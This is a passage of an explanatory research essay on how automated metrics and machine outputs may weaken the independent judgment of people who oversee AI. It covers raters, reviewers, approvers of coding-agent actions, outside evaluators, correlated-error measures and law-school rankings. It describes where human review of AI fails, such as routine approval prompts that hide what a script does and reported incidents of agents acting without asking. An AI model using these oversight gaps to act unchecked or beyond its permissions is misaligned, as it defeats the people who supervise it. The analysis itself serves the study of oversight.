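# Does adapting to automated metrics weaken the human judgment that AI oversight relies on?

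## What does AI oversight assume about the people who do it?

Human oversight of AI means that at least one person supervises an AI system, typically with the authority to influence what the system does or its effects. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses roughly this definition and treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. The European Union's AI Act requires such supervision for the systems it classes as high-risk. Many other policies call for something similar, but critics, most notably Green in a review of 41 policy documents, see little evidence that people can do what the policies expect.

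AI oversight relies on the judgment of a person, who has to notice when the machine is wrong. That requires some view of the case that did not come from the machine. But people are also scored by software. An *automated evaluator* is software that scores people or their decisions, with consequences for them, such as software that produces credit scores or ranks job applications. When people change their behavior because someone or something measures them, the change is called *reactivity*. It can be *improvement*, which means raising the score by getting better at what it stands for, or *gaming*, which means raising the score without getting better. It is harder to say whether reactivity also affects the people who supervise AI and makes them worse at it, partly because supervising AI covers several quite different jobs.

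### Four kinds of overseer

An *overseer* is a person whose task is to check, correct or approve what an AI system does, or to supply the judgments that developers use to train it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of shaping a language model's behavior, raters rank several possible answers to a prompt. Developers use the combined rankings to build a reward model that can score any answer, then train the language model toward answers that score highly. OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) this way. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) recounts how OpenAI's researchers compared prospective raters' choices with their own and treated agreement below 75% as grounds for a "soft" rejection.

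How much independence a rater needs depends on what the ratings are for, and Coyne distinguishes three purposes. Raters may apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge, in which case a rater who disagrees with the designers is mistaken. They may provide evidence about something other than the designers' preferences, such as whether a statement is true or what a community finds offensive. Or they may hold a kind of authority, as a representative sample of the public whose choices bind the designers. Testing raters against the designers' answers makes sense for the first purpose but defeats the third, because it screens out people whose views differ. OpenAI's researchers said they wanted the first. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement.

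A reviewer of single decisions looks at one output at a time and either accepts it or changes it (an *override*). *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that set up a small version of this job, in which computer scientists and psychologists checked the points an AI system had given to student tests. Participants had a sample solution and 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The job requires someone who could have graded the tests unaided, keeps reading closely even if most of the marks are right, and has the authority to change a mark.

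Other overseers approve actions before they happen. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands on a programmer's computer, and it may stop partway through a task to ask the programmer for permission. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said the same. The sample was not representative of developers in general.

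An approver needs to know what an action will do, but the request may not show this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt to run a script called setup.py. The prompt looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Of the study's 290 incident reports, 105 involved a weakness in user review, and in 80 cases the users had let the agent act without asking.

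Outside evaluators work for a separate organization and judge a whole system or a company's handling of it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted it.

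For this group, independence has mostly meant freedom from financial ties and outside control. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of evaluation organizations, adds full editorial control for evaluators and a ban on payment that depends on findings. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts the Forum's claims of independence, pointing to overlap among its members' boards, shared philanthropic funding and close ties with the AI industry. These connections give a reason to suspect that several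 evaluators might miss the same thing, though they don't show that any particular finding is wrong.

Independent assessors can also do little without access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations as assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who complained that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, which Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had also acknowledged two months earlier.

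### What the jobs require, and what "independent" means

Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers are effective only if they meet four conditions. They must have causal power, which is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. They also need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see a risk and to know what would reduce it. The third condition is self-control, which covers attention and fitness for the task, so a person too bored or exhausted to concentrate lacks it. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

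What overseers lack depends on their role. A developer facing an approval prompt has plenty of causal power, since refusing stops the action, but often has very little epistemic access. An outside evaluator may understand the system well but be able only to publish. A single rater has little influence once ratings are aggregated. Authority and knowledge may also be harder to separate than they seem. In the drone-crash experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

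Sterz and colleagues treat independent thinking as part of the overseer's surroundings that supports epistemic access, not as one of the four conditions. It deserves its own definition because a second opinion is useful mainly when it doesn't repeat the errors of the opinion under review. An *independent judgment* is one that a person forms from the case itself, so that its errors don't come from the machine's output or from how the person is scored.

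An independent judgment can be wrong. It can also match the machine's, as when a reviewer reads the student's answer and arrives at the same mark. Checking whether the reviewer or the machine is right requires *ground truth*, a correct answer established without relying on either. Independent judgment also differs from financial independence. An evaluator with no stake in a company may still absorb its view of which risks matter, and a salaried employee may judge a case entirely on its merits.

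### Help from a machine, and a score from one

Machines can compromise independence by two routes, and research on one says little about the other.

The familiar way for a metric to weaken human judgment is by assisting with a decision. A judge who sees a high computed score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend is more likely to find the risk high. Sterz and colleagues describe the score as an anchor that draws attention to the facts that fit it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking while that output is in view. It is most likely with systems that usually work well, because it is then quite rational to pay attention to other things.

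An *agreement metric* scores reviewers by how often they match a machine, a colleague or a consensus. Because the score has consequences, reviewers have a reason to guess the expected answer, even if they never see the machine's output. InstructGPT's applicants faced this pressure when they were scored against the researchers' answers, though no machine advised them. A developer who approves an agent's requests with little scrutiny, by contrast, may not be scored. Scoring and seeing the machine's output can both influence a reviewer when an employer counts how often she agrees with the system whose output is on her screen.

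The effect of an automated evaluator also depends on whom it scores. In the grading workshops, it scored the students, and the participants acted as overseers. A university could also rate its checkers by how often they upheld the AI's marks, though the workshops did not do this. Students adapt to the grading system by changing their answers, perhaps by adding phrases it rewards, which makes the answers more misleading to the checkers. Checkers rated this way would adapt by changing their verdicts on other people's work, so those verdicts would no longer be a check on the AI.

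### Conduct, standards and skill

If one of those checkers reads an original answer that the AI has marked too low and lets the mark stand, there are at least four possible explanations.

She may have seen the error and decided that overriding the score would cause her too much trouble. In that case she has changed what she does without changing her judgment, and if a colleague asked her privately she would say the student deserved more. Sterz and colleagues expect something like this where an override means filing a report, since a person who doubts that she can justify the change may not make it. The surveyed developers show how much conduct can differ from opinion even without a score. Of these developers, 64% were very or extremely concerned about agents having excessive permissions. Yet those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice were more likely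 to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who reported none (43%). Heavier use of agents does not seem to explain this, since the difference persisted when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examined how software practitioners grant permissions, likewise cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadline pressure and need not mean growing trust.

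Or her standards may have changed. After a year of upholding marks, she may have come to think that an answer like this one deserves the mark the AI gives it. She would defend the mark even in private, with no score at stake. This change is called *value capture* when a person adopts a simplified metric as her own goal, in place of the richer values the metric stood for. A change in standards is much harder to detect than a change in conduct, because she would report it as her honest opinion. It can also be for the better, if the AI has shown her something about grading that she had missed.

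A third possibility is that she still believes originality deserves credit, but has graded so little unaided that she no longer recognizes it on the page. This is *deskilling*, the loss of an ability through lack of unaided practice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) regards aviation as the best-established case. It reports that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but erodes their ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. An overseer uses these same abilities.

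A checker with automation bias approves the AI's mark because it is in front of her. If the mark were hidden and she were given a new answer, she would grade it correctly the same afternoon. Hiding the mark would not help a checker who has lost the skill or adopted the AI's standard. Removing the agreement metric would free a checker who was only protecting her score, but it might not change the others. All of these checkers look the same from outside, so a study that records only how often reviewers agree with the AI cannot distinguish between them.

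### The argument in four claims

The case that automated metrics weaken AI oversight depends on a chain of claims:

1. People adapt to automated evaluators.
2. The adaptation changes their judgment as well as their conduct.
3. It happens to overseers.
4. Oversight gets worse as a result.

People may not adapt to a score if they don't know how it works or if a better score isn't worth the trouble of changing. Overseers' judgment could still decline, because automation bias and lack of practice can weaken it without an automated evaluator. So evidence that oversight is getting worse somewhere is not, by itself, evidence that metrics are the cause.

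Adaptation might also change a rater's answers without changing her judgment. She can learn which answers the researchers favor and give those while keeping her own opinion. Oversight could still suffer, because the developers would train their model on the answers she gave. In this case, a better metric should bring her real opinion back into the data fairly quickly. That would not work if her standards had also shifted, because she would no longer hold a different opinion.

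Adapting to automated metrics might profoundly weaken the judgment of the people being scored without affecting overseers. A borrower gains directly by adapting to the score, whereas an overseer judges someone else's case, often with professional training, and many overseers may not be scored at all. InstructGPT shows that developers do score some overseers. But this is weaker evidence of an effect on their judgment than it first appears, because rejecting applicants who disagree with the developers changes who does the rating and does not necessarily change anyone's mind.

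Overseers could also adapt without harming oversight. If the metric compares reviewers' judgments with ground truth, learning to satisfy it may simply make them more accurate. If raters are there to apply the designers' preferences to more cases, the designers want them to conform. Even a reviewer who drifts toward the machine's answers will make fewer mistakes overall if the machine is more accurate than she was. But she loses the chance to catch the machine's own mistakes, and how much that matters depends on how serious they are and whether anyone else is still looking for them.

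## What is an independent judgment worth, and how can its loss be measured?

A reviewer catches a machine's error only if she judges that case correctly. Her value as a check therefore depends on which cases she gets wrong as well as how many.

Suppose a machine errs on 5% of cases and a reviewer on 10%. In 1,000 cases, the machine gets 50 wrong. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the machine's, she will also be wrong on 5 of those 50 and can catch the other 45. If their errors correlate at 0.5, she will be wrong on about 38 of the 50 and can catch only 12. Their error rates are unchanged, but more of her errors now fall on the cases the machine gets wrong, where a reviewer is needed.

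The share of cases on which both fail is

pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

where p is the machine's error rate and q is the reviewer's. The product pq is the share that chance alone would produce, here 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. To find the correlation r, write down a 1 for each case the machine got wrong and a 0 for each it got right, do the same for the reviewer, and correlate the two lists. The square root is the product of the two lists' standard deviations, and it converts the correlation back into a share of cases. Here it is about 0.065. Half of that is 0.033, and adding 0.005 gives 0.038. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, derive the formula from the definition of covariance, which for two such lists is the joint failure rate minus pq.

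In this example r can't go above about 0.69, because the reviewer and the machine have different error rates and so can't be wrong on exactly the same cases. At that maximum, the reviewer misses every error the machine makes.

When errors are rare, much smaller correlations matter too. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, imagine a hospital where clinicians err on 9.5% of cases, an AI model errs on 7.5%, and both err on 1.5%. The correlation is only about 0.1, but they err together 2.1 times as often as they would if their errors were independent (0.71%). Measured correlations can be higher. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared how people and AI models answered when asked to detect synthetic legal evidence in 999 images. The correlation between whether people were right and whether a given model was right ranged from 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66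 to 0.84 between models.

### Panels

Adding reviewers helps less than their number suggests if they make the same mistakes. Averaging opinions cancels out errors that only one person makes, but not those that everyone shares. A panel of n reviewers whose errors correlate at r carries about as much information as n/(1+(n−1)r) independent reviewers. For ten reviewers and a correlation of 0.3, that is 10/3.7, or about 2.7. The result cannot exceed 1/r, so even a thousand such reviewers would be worth fewer than 3.4 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that these ceilings tend to be remarkably low.

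The best recent measurements come from panels of language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences were logically related, and found that together they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Assuming annotators are interchangeable, Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. The formula applies to both people and models, but the correlations have to be measured separately for each.

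In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed each individual judge, so the effective number of votes does not predict accuracy. A single average can also hide the correlation that matters most, the judges' tendency to approve the same bad cases. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that correlations between models can differ between good and bad cases, so a panel that looks fairly independent overall might still have this tendency.

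### Agreement and override rates

An organization rarely knows r. It usually has a log showing how often its reviewers accepted the machine's output, but very different reviewers can produce the same log. In the table below, the machine is wrong on 5% of a set of yes-or-no cases.

| Reviewer | Reviewer's error rate | Correlation with machine's errors | Agreement with machine | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
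| Independent | 10% | 0 | 86% | 0.5% |
| Shares the machine's mistakes | 10% | 0.5 | 92.5% | 3.8% |
| Independent and more accurate | 2.7% | 0 | 92.5% | 0.14% |

A rise in agreement from 86% to 92.5% could mean that the reviewers have become much more accurate, in which case the errors that both they and the machine miss fall by almost three quarters. It could also mean that the reviewers have started making the machine's mistakes, and then those errors rise more than sevenfold. Nobody can tell from the log which has happened, and an employer who rewards agreement gives reviewers a further reason to raise it.

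A high override rate is no more reassuring. The independent reviewer in the first row overrides the machine on 140 cases in 1,000, and the machine was right on 95 of them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases. British regulators took a similar view. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), they wanted organizations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. The second condition is essential because we would expect even a careful reviewer to agree routinely with a good machine.

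It is hard to show that a reviewer has made a genuine assessment, though. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A record of their activity or confidence would have been misleading.

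Correcting agreement for chance gives a better measure. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of cases by chance. An existing measure called error consistency subtracts the agreement expected from the two accuracies from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the expected agreement, which is the largest value the difference could take. It gives about 0.47 for the second reviewer in the table and 0 for the third. But calculating it requires both accuracies, and therefore ground truth, which a log of approvals doesn't contain. Goel and colleagues also object that it treats two different wrong answers as agreement. This is a defect for oversight, because a reviewer who gives a different wrong answer has still drawn attention to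 the case.

Overlap between errors also doesn't show that the machine has influenced anyone. Suppose a tenth of the cases are hard. The machine errs on half of those and on nothing else, while the reviewer errs on three quarters of them and on one in 36 of the rest. Their overall error rates are again 5% and 10%, and both fail on 3.75% of cases, even if neither has ever seen the other's work. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) raised this problem in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, a study of breast screening in which a computer tool marked suspicious features on X-rays for a human reader. The reader might seem to follow the tool when both were failing on the same difficult X-rays.

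### Judgments before and after

One way to separate influence from shared difficulty is to record the reviewer's judgment before and after she sees the machine's output. If she changes a correct answer after seeing a wrong output, the output probably misled her. The output helped if it corrected a mistake she had made. Any overlap between her first answers and the machine's must have another source, such as shared difficulty.

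Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals do the first half of this comparison before they adopt a model. Clinicians record a diagnosis and plan without help, the model works from the same information, and evaluators score both against a reference standard. Each case then falls into one of four groups: both right, only the model wrong, only the clinician wrong, or both wrong. The hospital repeats the audit with clinicians using the model. Amoei and colleagues know of no published breakdown of this kind for a hospital's own cases.

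The model's answer also needs to be protected from the clinician's. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial, in which the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% when it answered first. An apparent second opinion from the model may therefore just repeat the clinician's.

Other studies compare people with and without AI help. In another trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, doctors' accuracy fell by 14 to 18 percentage points when a language model gave them incorrect recommendations, even though they had 20 hours of training in AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. The study attributed 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance to automation bias.

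These comparisons need many cases because joint failures are rare. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the joint failure rate is more than 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent, and auditing more cases if the margin of error includes that threshold. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000.

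### The machine's known errors

Comparing a reviewer's answers before and after she sees a system's output can miss slow changes in her judgment. If she has already adopted the system's standards, her first answer will resemble its output, so she will hardly change it and will appear independent.

An organization can detect this by collecting cases where it has confirmed that the machine was wrong, showing them to reviewers without the machine's output, and counting how often they give the machine's wrong answer. It would repeat the test at intervals with new cases of similar difficulty. Planting errors in the output would instead test whether reviewers notice them while they can see the output. A reviewer who had been approving bad outputs only to protect her score should do well when the output is hidden, provided the test doesn't count toward her score.

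The results mean little without her record on cases the machine gets right. If she increasingly repeats the machine's errors but does just as well on the other cases, she has probably absorbed its standards. If she is getting worse on all cases, loss of skill or fatigue is more likely. Strigini and colleagues make a similar comparison for readers who can see the tool's output. They subtract the reader's failure rate when the tool succeeds from her failure rate when it fails. In the example at the start, this difference is 0 for the independent reviewer. At a correlation of 0.5, it is about 0.69, because she fails on 75% of the machine's errors and under 7% of the other cases.

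The overlap in errors can still rise for other reasons. Amoei and colleagues warn that an updated model may be more accurate on average and yet err more often on the cases that clinicians also find difficult. The overlap would then grow even if the clinicians hadn't changed. Measuring it against a fixed version of the model avoids this problem, and a comparison group of people who don't use the model would show whether the cases had become harder.

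### A test for added information

A reviewer may be less accurate than an algorithm and still know something that it doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a statistical test for this, which works as follows:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions.
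3. Count the errors in the shuffled data, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Find the proportion of shuffles that do at least as well as the expert's real decisions. This is approximately the p-value.

If the expert relied only on the recorded inputs, the real decisions would do about as well as decisions shuffled between cases with identical recorded inputs. If the real decisions do better than nearly all the shuffles, the expert must have used information that the inputs leave out.

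Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency-room patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score, based on nine inputs such as pulse and blood pressure, is meant to help doctors decide whether to admit these patients. The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would have a bad outcome, such as needing urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or dying within 30 days. By this standard, the doctors were right 55% of the time. Admitting only the patients who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients with bad outcomes, compared with 99% for the doctors.

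Yet the doctors knew something the score did not reflect. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the decisions would have made the doctors' record worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2 (p < 0.001). They may, for example, have asked whether a patient took blood thinners, which the score ignores. A comparison of accuracy alone would have favored replacing the doctors with the score.

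The test requires known outcomes and assumes that the expert's decision doesn't affect them. That assumption fails for college advisers, whose job is to change what happens to students. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to these advisers in *Discretion in the Loop*. Five kinds of intervention passed, and the advisers' notes showed that they used information about students' personal and financial circumstances that the algorithm lacked. But the paper proves that when experts affect the outcome, observational data alone cannot establish that they acted with expertise.

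Matching cases is also difficult. A follow-up paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), sorted 2,893 of the patients into groups with identical inputs and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. It then grouped patients whom no algorithm of a chosen type could usefully tell apart, which reduced thousands of distinct patient profiles to seven groups. A system that reads whole documents would almost never see two identical inputs. Overseers may find it more practical to match cases on the machine's output, which the original test allows. The test would then show whether the reviewer adds anything to the machine's conclusion.

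Passing the test doesn't show that a reviewer is generally independent. In the emergency-room data, swapping decisions made no difference in 956 of the 1,000 pairs, so a reviewer could pass because of a few cases and copy the machine on the rest. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much human decisions could add to the AI's predictions, which is more useful for tracking a gradual decline than a pass-or-fail result.

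### When accuracy matters more

Independence is valuable only if disagreement prompts a further step, such as a second look at the case. Amoei and colleagues would send disputed cases to another clinician who judges them independently. If the reviewer's word is final, the decision is right whenever she is right, so the correlation between her errors and the machine's makes no difference. With the reviewer who has a 10% error rate, final decisions would be wrong twice as often as the machine's, however independent she was. A more accurate reviewer would be better even if she shared most of the machine's mistakes.

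Correlated errors can even help when an error by either the machine or the reviewer is enough to spoil a case, because fewer cases are spoiled if both err on the same ones. In the opening example, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the share of spoiled cases from 14.5% to 11.2%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves more generally that when failures are positively correlated, assuming independence overstates the chance that at least one part fails and understates the chance that two redundant parts fail together, which is what oversight normally exists to prevent.

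When an organization does re-examine disputed cases, a reviewer's accuracy has to improve a great deal to make up for lost independence. A reviewer who errs on only 2% of cases, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the machine's, will miss the machine's error on 1% of all cases, twice as many as the independent reviewer who errs on 10%. But she disagrees with the machine on 5% of cases instead of 14%, so an organization that can't re-examine 14% of cases might reasonably choose her. If she erred on fewer than 0.5% of cases, she would be the better choice at any correlation, because she and the machine can't both be wrong more often than she is wrong.

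Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that whether a panel of leading models or a more independent panel did better depended on the gap in their members' accuracy. On one set of comparisons, three leading models averaged 92% accuracy, and their errors correlated at 0.56. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for a more independent panel of eleven whose members averaged 78%. On a second set, where the three leading models were only slightly more accurate, the more independent panel was right 71.3% of the time, against 68.0% for the leading models.

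Overlap can also do harm when a person fails to recognize it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who double-counts facts she already knows when a machine's recommendation is partly based on them. In the model, she benefits from the recommendation when there is little overlap. With moderate overlap, a weak machine makes her decisions worse, and only a considerably stronger one improves them. With high overlap, deciding with the machine's help is never the best option, and it is better for her to decide alone if the machine is weak and for the machine to decide alone if it is strong.

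## How do rankings and automated assessments change the people they measure?

US News & World Report has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the effects for years, and their work on reactivity is among the most detailed. A law school is very different from an overseer, and the ranking is only loosely an automated evaluator because it scores institutions with a published formula. But the ranking had real consequences for the people who ran the schools, and it has lasted long enough for them to adapt more than once.

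For much of that time, reputation surveys made up 40% of a school's score. Admissions figures, chiefly entrance-test scores and college grades, made up 25%. Graduates' success in finding jobs and passing the bar exam counted for 20%, and resources such as spending per student made up the remaining 15%.

Espeland and Sauder set out their account in the article *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and the book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). The book draws on more than 200 interviews with deans, other administrators and students, and on online discussions among applicants. Interviews are a good way to learn how the pressure worked inside a school, but they are weaker evidence of how much effect the ranking had. There was no comparable group of schools that US News did not rank, and deans have reason to blame the ranking for unpopular decisions.

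### Self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration

A ranking can start out wrong and become accurate because people believe it. Suppose two schools are equally good, but small differences in their figures put one several places above the other. Applicants with the best test scores then choose the higher-ranked school. The ranking formula includes those scores, so the gap between the schools widens.

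Espeland and Sauder call this a *self-fulfilling prophecy*, and they found that it also worked through people other than applicants. The reputation surveys asked professors, lawyers and judges about far more schools than anyone could know well, so respondents relied on reputations that earlier rankings had helped to create. Some universities also considered the ranking when they divided their budgets. An auditor ten years later would find that the higher-ranked school did have stronger students and more money, and might conclude that the formula had been accurate from the start.

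The second mechanism is *commensuration*, which turns differences in kind into differences in number. Before the rankings, one school might train academic researchers while another served a poor local community, and an applicant had to decide which kind of education she wanted. On a single scale, the only difference shown between the two schools is, say, eleven places. The scale leaves out whatever the formula doesn't count and makes every school compete with every other.

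Commensuration also penalizes schools for keeping distinctive missions. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) summarizes Espeland and Sauder's findings. Schools that kept to a mission outside the formula fell in the rankings, and donations and student interest then dropped sharply. Most schools eventually gave up their original missions and reorganized admissions and teaching around the ranking.

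A single dominant ranking may be worse in this respect than several competing ones. In *Strength in Numbers?* (2006), Sauder and Espeland compared law schools with business schools, which several publications rank by different methods. A business school that does badly in one ranking can often point to another, so no single formula has as much power over it.

### What the schools changed

Espeland and Sauder sort the effects into three groups: schools moved resources, redefined jobs and gamed the figures.

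The clearest shift in resources was in financial aid. Schools spent more of it attracting applicants with high test scores, which left less for applicants who needed the money. They also paid for glossy brochures for the people who filled in the reputation surveys.

The ranking formula changed school staff's jobs by making some tasks count for more. Admissions staff had to protect the median test score, so they had less freedom to take a chance on an unusual applicant. A graduate with no known job could lower the school's score, so career advisers tracked down graduates to find out whether they had jobs, using time they could have spent advising students.

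Schools often gamed the rankings in ingenious ways. For years US News left part-time students out of its admissions figures, and some schools moved applicants with weak scores into part-time programs. Others admitted a smaller first-year class and filled the remaining places with transfer students, whose scores didn't count either. Some hired their own graduates into short-term jobs. A few people lied about their school's numbers. Villanova University's law school disclosed in 2011 that it had reported false admissions data, and in 2012 the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, fined the University of Illinois $250,000 for the same offense.

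It isn't always obvious which of these changes count as gaming. Preparing students better for the bar exam is a real improvement. Hiring a graduate for a few months is gaming, because it raises the employment figure without making anyone more employable. A scholarship for a high scorer is harder to classify. It makes the school's class stronger on paper, but mostly by taking a student from another school, so legal education as a whole gains nothing. Formal models distinguish gaming from improvement more exactly.

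### Compliance or value capture?

All of this could have happened without changing anyone's mind. A dean may think the ranking is foolish and still try to raise her school's position because her budget depends on it. Sociologists of organizations would even expect her to satisfy the measure on paper while protecting the school's real work.

In *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009), Sauder and Espeland ask why law schools had so little success at this. They draw on Michel Foucault, who argued that constant observation and comparison with a norm lead people to police themselves. In their account, staff internalized the ranking in three ways. They were anxious about falling. The prospect of managing the number also drew them in, since managing it takes close study of how it works. Even administrators who fought the ranking had to keep following it.

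Becoming preoccupied with a number is different from believing in it, though. Nguyen's account of value capture helps separate the two. For him, a person's values are captured only if the metric, exactly as given, dominates her reasoning in some part of her life, whether her values were already settled or still developing.

People can use a score without value capture if they keep checking it against what they care about. Nguyen's example is a person who wants to feel healthier and takes up a step counter because "healthier" is too vague to act on each morning. After a few months he asks whether he does feel better, and he changes the target or drops it if he doesn't. Likewise, a would-be immigration activist may want to attend a highly ranked law school because it will give her influence. She will still accept a lower-ranked one that teaches the work she wants to do, whereas an applicant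 whose values have been captured goes to the highest-ranked school that admits her.

By this standard, Nguyen thinks the law schools are an uncertain case, since administrators may only have been responding to bad incentives. He thinks prospective students are a clear case because, according to Espeland and Sauder, most of them seemed to care about rank for its own sake. But employers care about rank too, so some of those students were being practical, and it is hard to tell which ones from online discussions. Nguyen's other example involves fewer incentives. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report explaining how crude the number was. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to improve their rank. No money or other concrete reward depended on it, though they may have wanted the prestige.

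Nguyen also distinguishes capture of a whole value from *application capture*, in which a person still describes her values as she always did but uses the metric to decide whether she has met them. An academic may sincerely say she cares about understanding and then judge each of her articles by its citations. This form is the most likely to affect an overseer and the hardest to detect by asking people what they value. A reviewer may say she cares only about getting the right answer, even though she has come to treat whatever the system usually approves as right.

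So a test for capture has to use particular cases. An investigator could remove the reward and see whether the person still follows the metric. The investigator could also show her a case where the metric and its purpose clearly conflict, and ask in private which result is better. A captured person should keep following the metric in the first test, and in the second should prefer the result the metric favors or fail to see the conflict. Habit could produce the same result in the first test for a while, so the investigator would need to repeat it after some months.

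Nguyen doesn't argue that capture is always bad. A ready-made value is clear, motivating and easy to justify to other people. But he objects that institutions design their metrics to count and compare things on a large scale, and a person who adopts them unchanged stops using her own experience to adjust her aims. For an overseer, that experience includes odd cases that the metric's designers didn't foresee.

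### The law schools' revolt

In November 2022 Yale Law School, then ranked first, announced that it would stop giving US News its data. Harvard followed the same day, and more than 40 schools had joined them by early 2023. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, said the ranking formula discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers and giving need-based aid. She complained that US News treated graduates on school-funded public-interest fellowships almost as if they were unemployed.

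US News kept ranking the schools, relying on data that the American Bar Association makes public, and it agreed to give fellowships full credit. It also changed the formula:

| Part of the score | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation surveys | 40% | 25% |
| Entrance-test scores and college grades | 20% | 9% |
| Jobs ten months after graduation | 14% | 33% |
| Bar exam results | 3% | 25% |

Yale and Stanford tied for first place in the new ranking. In 2024 US News began averaging job and exam results over two years, which reduces swings caused by a single small class. It ranked the protesting schools again in 2024 and 2025.

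Gerken's complaints suggest that at least some deans had been complying knowingly. They could say exactly where the formula departed from what they valued, which is hard for someone captured by a metric. But Yale risked little by protesting, since it had held first place for decades and no school could leave the ranking by withholding its data. Deans' public statements are also weak evidence about admissions officers who had spent whole careers protecting a median.

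The new formula cut the weight of entrance scores and grades by more than half, which comes close to the first test for capture. A school that had only been complying should now spend less to attract high scorers. If it spends as much as before, its staff may have come to see high scores as the definition of a good class. They may also have a practical reason, since applicants and employers still look at those scores.

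### When people think a machine is judging them

The law schools knew the formula, at least in outline. People who apply for a job through an automated system usually don't, but experiments suggest that they still adapt, based on their guess about the formula.

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, most of them recruited online. In the basic design, participants applied for a college place or a job and learned that either an AI or a person would assess them. When they then described how they approach tasks, those who expected an AI described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than those who expected a person.

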